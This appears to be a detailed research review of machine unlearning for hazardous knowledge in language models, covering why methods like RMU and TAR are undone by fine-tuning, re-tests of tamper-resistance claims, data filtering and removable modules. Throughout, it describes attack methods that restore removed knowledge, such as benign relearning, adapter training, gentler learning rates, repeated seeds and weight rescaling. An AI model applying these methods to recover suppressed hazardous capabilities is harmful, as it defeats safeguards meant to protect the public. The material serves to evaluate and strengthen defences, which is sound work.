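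The second pattern appeared in models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. In these models, the answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. ifeng reports that unlearning had strengthened a group of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, making their activations 3 to 50 times larger, or hundreds of times larger with TAR.

Łucki and colleagues' results on biology fit this division. Logit Lens, which reads a model's answer from a middle layer, recovered some knowledge from the NPO model but almost none from the RMU model. That makes sense if NPO blocks an answer after the model has formed it, while RMU disrupts the processing before the model forms one.

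#### Resetting a few dozen neurons

In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap reset only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from removing a direction, because resetting a neuron copies something back from the original model, which could in principle include part of the missing knowledge.

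In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took changing between 44 and 273 neurons, ifeng reports. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions, though they could easily be blocking those answers.

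In the companion study, a model that lost a fact also gave a plausible wrong answer in its place. When the pair interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why removing hazardous facts selectively is hard. It contributes the word "John" to the names of both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove a fact about hacking could also weaken a fact about the Bible.

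#### Measuring what remains

A developer may want to know how much knowledge is left without first working out how the unlearning method hid it. Goel and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the information that a model's internal representations share before and after unlearning, which they treat as residual knowledge. They found that residual knowledge correlated with vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct forgotten data. They also turn the measure into a risk score that could determine when a system withholds an answer. The correlation helps a developer decide which models to examine first, but it does not show that a model with a low score is safe.

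Researchers can check erasure more directly in a network small enough to interpret. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses a two-layer network trained on a logical formula made of several clauses. Each clause stands for a concept, and a researcher can see in the weights which neurons encode it. After applying an unlearning method such as gradient ascent, the researcher can check the weights to see whether the target clause is gone and the others are intact. Researchers can't yet do this for knowledge of virology in a model with seven billion weights.

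### Why a small change is easy to reverse

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that fine-tuning easily reverses unlearning because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, which is also why rounding them can undo it. If the weights that support an ability are still there, fine-tuning only has to reconnect them to the model's output, which takes much less training than building the ability again.

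*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. The main network, ResNet-18, learned to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes. The team then tried to make it unlearn 500 of the photographs and trained a second network without those 500 for comparison.

The team chose atypical photographs, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has memorised them. Most networks will recognise an ordinary picture of an aeroplane whether or not they have seen it before, so a correct answer on one would not show whether unlearning had worked. The retrained network classified about half of the atypical aeroplanes correctly.

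Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten photographs to about 50%, matching retraining on this measure. The team then fine-tuned the unlearned networks and the retrained one on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. Accuracy on those photographs rose to nearly 100% in the networks unlearned with SCRUB, random relabelling or circuit breakers (the later extension of RMU), but stayed at about 50% in the retrained network.

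Because the experiment includes a retrained network for comparison, it is some of the clearest evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning. The team found the same pattern when they drew the 500 photographs from all ten classes, when they used a larger network, and when they used two other image collections. Recovery was slightly weaker when they replaced the retain set with new photographs, which suggests that revisiting the original training data helps bring back what the network learned alongside it.

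#### Two measures of how far the model has moved

Not all methods failed equally, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which ones did. The simplest is the distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights θ′:

$$d = \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2}.$$

The methods most vulnerable to relearning had moved the weights only a short distance. More resistant methods, such as training on the retain set while shrinking the weights, had moved them further.

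The other property is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie between the two. The researcher mixes the weights in different proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\theta',$$

and tests the network at several values of α from 0 to 1. If it works well all the way along, the two models are linearly connected. If it fails somewhere in the middle, a barrier separates them. The team found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, but none between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB. Without a barrier, further training can move the weights back towards the original without passing through a stage where the network performs badly.

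The team then used both ideas to design new methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, CBFT, is designed to create a barrier. It did so, but it moved the weights less and resisted relearning less well than the other two. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor of resistance.

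The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. This makes sense for Weight Distortion, because with enough noise a network would lose everything it had learned, and the repair would amount to training it again from scratch.

Distance is a useful warning sign, but it cannot prove erasure. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Reordering all the neurons this way would move the weights a long distance without removing any knowledge. A developer who cites distance as evidence still has to run a relearning test.

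Distance also does not explain every kind of recovery. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their unlearned networks, accuracy on the forgotten photographs stayed level until the precision fell to about 8 bits, when the whole network collapsed. If a short distance were enough for rounding to restore forgotten data, rounding should have restored the photographs after SCRUB. The team suggests that language models are different because they have so many more weights, which lets unlearning change each one by a smaller amount.

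The results also come from small networks and specific photographs, not from a whole field of knowledge such as virology. But RMU fits the pattern. It changes weights in only three layers, which probably keeps the distance short, and a little fine-tuning undoes most of its effect.

### Which texts bring knowledge back

A short distance helps to explain why relearning is quick, but not why some texts restore more knowledge than others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, argues that similarity of sentence form matters more than topic, so a text phrased like the forget set can restore forgotten answers even if it is about another subject. Researchers reported in January 2026 that fine-tuning in one hazardous domain can restore knowledge of another, which suggests that unlearning suppresses something the domains have in common.

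The most detailed explanation is in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a May paper by Xiao, Xu and colleagues. They collected a model's activations on the forget set and found their principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and reflect features that many texts share, while the many minor components carry more of what is specific to each text.

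For each component **v**, the team measured how far fine-tuning reversed the effect of unlearning. With average activations **h**₀ before unlearning, **h**₁ after it and **h**₂ after the attack, the share reversed is

$$\frac{(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)\cdot\mathbf{v}}{(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot\mathbf{v}}.$$

A value of 1 means the attack undid the whole change. Gradient ascent had changed mostly the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

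Xiao and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the share reversed after *T* steps of fine-tuning:

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component and *c* is a constant. Suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 99% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change in the second. The formula treats the model as roughly linear during training, so real models will follow it only loosely, and it assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant components as the forget set.

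If this explanation is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the dominant components. The team tested that with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes those components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows RMU's accuracy on held-out questions, in per cent, after fine-tuning on the other questions:

| Held-out questions | Original model | RMU, after attack | RMU with MCU, after attack |
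|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 64.3 | 54.9 |

MCU helped with dates but made almost no difference on the hazardous subjects. One possible reason is that RMU with MCU still pushes every hazardous text towards the same random vector. The distortion is then a feature that all those texts share, and fine-tuning can remove it for all of them at once.

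MCU worked better when combined with CIR, an existing technique that filters dominant components out of each weight update. After the attack, RMU with CIR scored 50.5% on cybersecurity, and adding MCU lowered that to 43.3% with almost no loss of general ability. The team also used a different unlearning method with CIR to compare removing the dominant components with removing the same number of middle-ranking or random ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 31.6% with the dominant components removed, 36.9% with middle-ranking ones removed and 37.6% with random ones removed. This order matches the theory, but each score probably comes from fewer than 157 questions, which would make the margin of error at least seven points.

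#### Where the explanations agree and compete

All three explanations treat the knowledge as still present in the weights. They also agree that unlearning changes something that many texts share, so reversing it for one text reverses it for others. This would account for Deeb and Roger's result, in which fine-tuning on some facts brought back unrelated ones. The explanations differ over what the shared feature is, and so over which text should work best for an attacker:

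| Explanation | Text that should restore the most | Unlearning that should last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence form | Text phrased like the forget set, on any subject | Unlearning the same facts in many different phrasings |
| Dominant components | Text that varies along the same main directions as the forget set | Changes confined to minor components |
| Shared hazardous features | Hazardous text from any field | Unlearning several hazardous fields together |

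The explanations could overlap. Sentence form is a feature many texts share, so some dominant components may well encode it, and some could also encode whatever hazardous subjects have in common.

Earlier experiments offer a partial test. In Hu and colleagues' test of gradient ascent, German background text worked almost as well as English. It shared the topic but not the wording, so meaning seems to matter there as well as form. The forum study suggests that meaning matters less for RMU, because school mathematics problems restored most of the lost biology accuracy. Those problems share neither topic nor hazard with WMDP biology and resemble it only loosely in form, since both are sets of questions.

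The mathematics result is easier to explain by how RMU works. If a single distortion blocks all the biology answers, any training that happens to weaken it will bring many of them back. But training on the same mathematics problems restored little in the model taught to say it does not know, so a single rule about the attacker's text is unlikely to hold for every unlearning method.

This matters to a company that offers a fine-tuning API and hopes to prevent relearning by screening customers' uploads. Rejecting text about dangerous biology would stop the most obvious attempts, but not a customer who uploads harmless text with the right phrasing or hacking text that restores biology knowledge. With a model like RMU's, it might not stop a customer who uploads arithmetic problems.

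## Testing defences built to withstand fine-tuning

Some developers accept the wider threat model that Li and colleagues ruled out for RMU, in which anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and they try to make that fine-tuning fail. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning or editing that a safeguard survives. If developers claim that a safeguard is tamper-resistant, they can't answer a relearning attack by saying that they never meant to cover fine-tuning. The dispute is then over how much fine-tuning, and what kind, they said the safeguard would survive.

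### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on WMDP, developed a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, each a single update. They excluded attackers who could afford a large share of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

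TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning method, similar to RMU, that turns the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. On its own this would not survive fine-tuning. The developer then repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and let a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy for 64 steps.
2. Run hazardous text through the attacked copy and measure how well it predicts that text.
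3. Work out which change to the attacked copy's weights would make it predict the text worse.
4. Apply that change to the model that the developer will release, along with a change that protects its performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

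The first term averages over simulated attacks and is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text. The second is low when the released model still works on everything else. The two λs weight the two terms.

Steps 3 and 4 are approximate. To find the best change exactly, the developer would have to trace how each released weight affects the outcome of all 64 attack steps, which takes far too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so a change that helps after the shift should also help before it. This ignores how the attack would change if it started from different weights.

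The team also had to choose how to define "worse" in step 3. When they trained TAR to raise the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell again as the attacker recovered. Rewarding high entropy, the spread-out uncertainty that BLADE also aims for, worked better, and the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the biology version in 26 ways, varying the data, the length of training and the training method. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the MMLU score covering only subjects unrelated to biology:

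| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

On average, the attacks restored 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed but only 17% of what TAR had removed. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by nearly 13 points, much more than RMU did.

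The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that its defence, TAR, resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The abstract of the 2025 conference version says "hundreds of steps", and the attacks in the revised paper run for 500 steps by default. A record of TAR's claim should include both wordings and their dates. The revised paper also cites an outside re-test from December 2024.

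### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, carried out that re-test. They attacked the released TAR model with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, well within the original claim, and used no other kind of attack because TAR's developers had considered only fine-tuning. They then changed the test in small ways:

| Change to the test | Result on WMDP biology |
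|---|---|
| Same attacks, repeated with different random seeds | The best run of each attack passed 60% |
| A widely used training program instead of TAR's own | Attacks became more reliable |
| Learning rate raised more gradually at the start | Accuracy largely recovered, with few failed runs |
| Fine-tuning small adapters instead of all the weights | Accuracy largely recovered |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | Accuracy largely recovered |

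The random seeds, which determine chance events in training such as the order of the examples, matter most for judging the original results. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three repeated attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw over five runs, so the original report was accurate but incomplete, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run. If an attack works one time in three, an attacker who runs it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

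Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because TAR's weights produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Gradients determine how far training moves each weight, and these led to updates so large that they probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attacker can avoid this by starting with smaller updates. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy measure partly because the alternative hindered the attacker only at the beginning, but TAR's defence against these attacks still seems to have depended mainly on making the first steps difficult.

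The recovery from the retain set shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, as it did for RMU. Qi and colleagues found something similar with RepNoise, an earlier defence that scrambles a model's activations for harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model largely went back to answering such requests.

One weakness showed up without any fine-tuning. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies. After these tests, TAR's developers independently released a corrected version, because biology text had got into the early version's retain set by mistake. The chat format did not raise the corrected model's score, but the model often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as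 "What is microbiology?".

The damage went well beyond biology. The corrected model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 65.7% to 55.0%, probably because the model only has to produce a letter on a multiple-choice test. The share of other harmful requests it answered also rose, from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test, perhaps because TAR had weakened its earlier refusal training.

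#### Why an average can hide a failure

Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that training adapters could defeat TAR, but only two of the original 28 attacks used adapters. Suppose those two restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 30%. The average would be 32.5%, which looks like a strong defence, even though any attacker who tried adapters would recover nearly all the lost accuracy. The average is useful for comparing methods, but security claims should be based on the worst result.

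Adding more attacks of the same type doesn't solve this, because an attacker who has read the paper will look for one that it left out. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model used the same dataset with different training settings.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) test their own defence, which divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while it keeps C, and finally unlearn all three. This is meant to build several separate blocks on the knowledge, so that removing one leaves others in place. When they used this method with RMU on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on B restored C but not A.

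Replacing the multiple-choice questions in the attack with ordinary text on the same subjects raised recovery by an average of 10% when training on later parts and testing on earlier ones. Some of the added protection remained, but a test with questions alone would have overstated it. An attacker with material from A can also recover more than an attacker with material from C, so the method protects some parts better than others.

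*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports the same kind of weakness in safeguards built specifically to resist fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a good result against fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model on their own computers can change its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

### What a step budget measures

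Qi and colleagues compare a limited security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so it covers both the tools and the time. The claim "resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning" is a threat model that states the length of the attack but not the data, the training method or the number of attempts.

The budget is also hard to interpret because the attacker chooses how many examples to process in each step. 300 steps cover 19,200 examples at 64 per step, but only 2,400 at eight per step. A step count for one run also omits any failed runs before it.

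This affects how to read the most recent broad assessment, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, August 2026). They write that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. To their knowledge, however, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, even for methods designed to resist tampering. Many other unlearning and safety-training methods fail within dozens of steps.

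The contrast may be smaller than it sounds, because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. Several hundred steps could easily involve tens of thousands of examples. The gap is real for TAR, though, because its developers first claimed that it withstood thousands of steps, and the outside attacks succeeded with 1,000.

Whatever the unit, these budgets are small for a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who has already written the code and rented the computers for 100 steps can run 1,000 with little more effort than waiting longer. A defence that withstands a fixed number of steps therefore protects better against people who fine-tune a model with no intention of undoing its safeguards than against someone who keeps training until the knowledge returns.

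A useful budget would be hard for the attacker to exceed. A limit on computing time rarely is, but a limit on good training data might be. Collecting reliable text on a hazardous subject may require expert help, and the number of distinct tokens reflects that difficulty better than the number of training steps.

### Filtering the training data

TAR and RMU both start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the learning by filtering the training data. Li and colleagues had objected to filtering because an attacker can add the information back by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning that would take.

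Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team built by having a language model extract key terms from the WMDP biology forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, which decides whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

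The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strongest filter skips the classifier and drops every document that the blocklist flags, about 8% of the main training data. This also removes a lot of harmless biology, but the team saw no loss on tests of general ability. They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, and did not aim to compete with commercial models.

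Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, so a model could gain about 20 points over random guessing without knowing any biology. Attacks that fine-tune on multiple-choice questions could teach a model this habit, and the recovery rates in such studies may therefore be partly due to it. To avoid this problem, O'Brien and colleagues used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and a second test that scores each answer separately without showing the alternatives.

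#### The attack and its cost

In their strongest fine-tuning attack, the team trained the models on the WMDP biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected by circuit breaking, which the team had added after ordinary training. They left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate.

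Even here, the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard a model is to teach, because steps vary in size. In the experiment from *Beyond Data Filtering* described earlier, a model that had never seen the unwanted material learned it in 350 steps, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000. But the 350 steps were much larger and used 92 million tokens of forget text, nearly a third as many as the 10,000 steps did. The models and targets also differed, so neither the step counts nor the token counts can show which model was harder to teach.

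O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their budget of 10,000 steps is not very large in absolute terms. They hope that getting data will be the real obstacle for attackers. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions, and dangerous text could be harder to assemble than this substitute. But nobody knows how good the text has to be. If an attacker can succeed with a few public textbooks, the cost of building WMDP is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

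The test with harmless text shows more about what the models know. The team fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia articles for as long as in the main attack. The model with circuit breaking quickly recovered its biology knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve, probably because they had little hidden biology knowledge to recover. The filtered models are also useful for comparison because they were trained in the same way but without most of the hazardous material. Researchers have no such model for Zephyr-7B.

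#### Where filtering falls short

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using a document in its prompt. The models trained on filtered data still did well on biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then asked questions with the answer in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers afterwards that a model contains knowledge it shouldn't.

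O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from many sources. Casper and colleagues mention a test of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which one form of filtering was ineffective. They suggest that the result may depend on how a developer filters the data, but companies often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

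### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering a model's training data withholds knowledge from every user, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask about viruses. Several groups have tried to confine such knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early defence of this kind. In ordinary training, every example can change any weight. Gradient routing limits which weights certain examples can change, so that what the model learns from them collects in one place. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers directed what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, then removed those units.

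After removal, the model was briefly retrained on virology text to test whether the knowledge would return. Its prediction error on the WMDP biology forget set was still 0.182 higher than before removal, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational text. Removal affected much more than the 20 labelled tokens, probably because related knowledge had gathered in the same units. This matters because developers cannot label every hazardous sentence.

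*Beyond Data Filtering*, which researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published in December 2025, refines the idea into a method called Selective Gradient Masking. The developer marks some weights as removable. On unwanted text, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but training updates only the removable ones. On ordinary text, training also includes passes with the removable weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero.

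Selective Gradient Masking refines gradient routing by changing what the developer blocks. Gradient routing blocks the training signal as it passes through the activations, which also changes the signal that reaches other weights. It still lets some unwanted text update weights that the developer means to keep. Selective Gradient Masking blocks the updates to those weights directly. The part of the model that remains is therefore closer to what filtering would produce, though it still trained alongside weights that contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering is a demanding standard, since it resisted relearning for seven times as many steps as RMU in the paper's test.

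#### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds units to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but updates only the module.

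The main experiment used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised hazardous code. Because the developer can keep or delete each module separately, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. To get the same choice from filtering, the developer would need 16 training runs.

Anthropic's summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, reports that deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did, with no loss of general performance. This held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The researchers also simulated an attacker who fine-tunes on a small amount of hazardous data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while a little fine-tuning reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training. The protection became relatively harder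 to get round as the models grew.

These results are promising, but the fine-tuning used only "a small amount" of data. The *Deep Ignorance* attack, with 305 million tokens, would be a useful next test. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

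GRAM would suit the structured access that Li and colleagues proposed. A provider could give most users a model without the virology module and approved laboratories the full model. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module before publishing, because anyone who downloaded the model could switch a disabled module back on without fine-tuning.

### Identical outputs, different speeds of relearning

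In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of knowledge from a model's weights does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it. Filtering and removable modules seem to rely on the assumption that it should, because the attacker has to start from scratch. Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise, one of the defences that Qi and colleagues broke.

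Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. The output equals the input when both weights are 1. The same is true when *a* is 8 and *b* is 1/8, so no one could tell the two versions apart from their outputs.

Now suppose somebody trains both to double their input. In each step, training changes each weight in proportion to the other one, because a small change in *b* has a large effect when *a* is large. For an input of 1, the change in the output after one step is roughly

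$$\eta\,(y - ab)\,(a^2 + b^2),$$

where η is the learning rate and *y* is the target. With a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first model's output rises from 1 to 1.02. The second model's output rises from 1 to 1.64. Neither had any knowledge of the new task, but the second learns it about 32 times faster in that first step.

Language models contain many such pairs. Attention, the part of the network that relates words in a text to one another, multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys. Anyone with the weights can multiply the query weights by a number α and divide the key weights by α. The model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning now moves the weights differently. The change takes one pass through the weight file and requires no training data.

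#### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues rescaled two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, then fine-tuned them on WMDP biology for 293 steps. The table gives averages over three runs, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Scaling (α) | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on held-out examples | Typical steps to 60% on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
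| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Strongly filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Strongly filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

At the original scaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, but after rescaling it fitted the training examples just as fast. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge unless the tester has tried other scalings. A developer could make a model look tamper-resistant by rescaling it, but an informed attacker could undo the rescaling in minutes.

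Rosati and colleagues at one point call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged, which is too strong a claim for this evidence. Accuracy on training examples partly measures how fast a model memorises them. On held-out examples, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three runs that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also uses a more favourable scaling for the filtered model only. To learn how much filtering helps, a tester would have to find the scaling at which each model learns fastest and compare the models at those settings.

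The attack was also short, at 293 steps compared with 10,000, and used plain gradient descent. Many attacks, including those Qi and colleagues ran on TAR, adjust the size of the update for each weight, and the simple formula doesn't apply to them without further analysis. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

O'Brien and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks than theirs probably existed. The rescaling result weakens their claim about how long a filtered model resists fine-tuning on hazardous text, but it has much less bearing on their test with Wikipedia articles. The attacker in that test supplied no hazardous biology, so faster learning would have given the model little hazardous knowledge.

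#### Erasure and tamper resistance are separate claims

Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing an example, that a model can learn the target in one step even when its weights and outputs contain no information about the hazardous data. They use the same kind of measure of information that Deeb and Roger use to define erasure. The model in the example has useful general features and lacks only the last connection between those features and the answers. A large language model could be in a similar position with a hazardous subject if it knows most of the surrounding chemistry and biology.

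A model can therefore relearn quickly even after its knowledge has been erased, and a model could also contain hidden knowledge that is hard to reach by fine-tuning. A developer who promises erasure should test whether any knowledge comes back without being taught, while one who promises tamper resistance should test how easily an attacker can teach the subject, whatever the model knew before. Moving the weights far from the original does not guarantee resistance, because rescaling also moves them, although distance did predict resistance in the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied.

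Some researchers have begun to design defences that target how fast a model learns. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had never seen 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They applied four existing unlearning methods as a precaution, then taught the model facts about those authors. The methods had lowered the model's initial ability to reproduce the facts, but it could still learn them. Its score for reproducing them rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU.

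Their own method looks for the units that change most when a disposable copy of the model learns similar material. It then pushes those units' inputs far below zero, where the units pass on almost nothing and training can barely change them. In their tests, this slowed learning more than existing unlearning methods did. A re-test would need to give the attacker time to look for other attacks, including ways to raise those inputs again before fine-tuning begins.

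The objection also applies to GRAM, because its researchers judged it partly by how hard it was to retrain compared with a filtered model. Two models that relearn at the same speed under one attack may relearn at different speeds after rescaling.

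## Judging the reply that an attack lies outside the threat model

When fine-tuning restores knowledge that a developer tried to remove, the developer may reply that they never claimed to stop an attacker who can fine-tune. This reply is fair when a critic has tested the wrong thing, but developers can also use it to excuse a method from a test it ought to pass.

### The case for the reply

Anyone with a model's weights, a library of virology papers and enough computing power can train the model on the papers until it has learned them. No unlearning method can prevent this, not even exact unlearning, because a model that never saw the papers can still learn them. If that counted as a failure, every method would fail, and the result wouldn't help anyone tell good methods from bad ones.

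Security researchers accept that a defence can assume limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. They argue that developers have to assume reasonable limits, since an unlimited attacker could change the model's weights. Stating the limits also makes a claim falsifiable, because other people then know which experiment would disprove it.

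To adapt one of their examples, suppose that the developers of an image classifier promise that it resists any alteration δ whose total size is at most 1.5:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 1.5.$$

A critic then fools the classifier by changing every pixel by 0.1. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the total size of the change is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, which is over the limit. Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research, because it suggests that the defence may not help much in practice, but they would not call it a break. Carlini later helped write the re-test of TAR, which followed the same rule by using only fine-tuning attacks.

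A limited promise can also be useful. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of malware detectors that use machine learning. Companies often deploy them assuming that a determined attacker can get past them, because they can still catch familiar malware from unskilled attackers. Similarly, unlearning that works only against people who type questions into a chatbot would cover most of the chatbot's users.

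### The case against it

The reply answers a complaint about security, but critics of unlearning often dispute the claim that it erases knowledge. Because erasure is a property of the weights, finding the knowledge there contradicts a developer's claim that unlearning removed it, no matter what access the experimenter had.

The point about training doesn't apply to most relearning attacks either. Any model will learn virology from enough virology papers, but not from school mathematics problems, and training on such problems restored 92% of the biology accuracy that one RMU model had lost.

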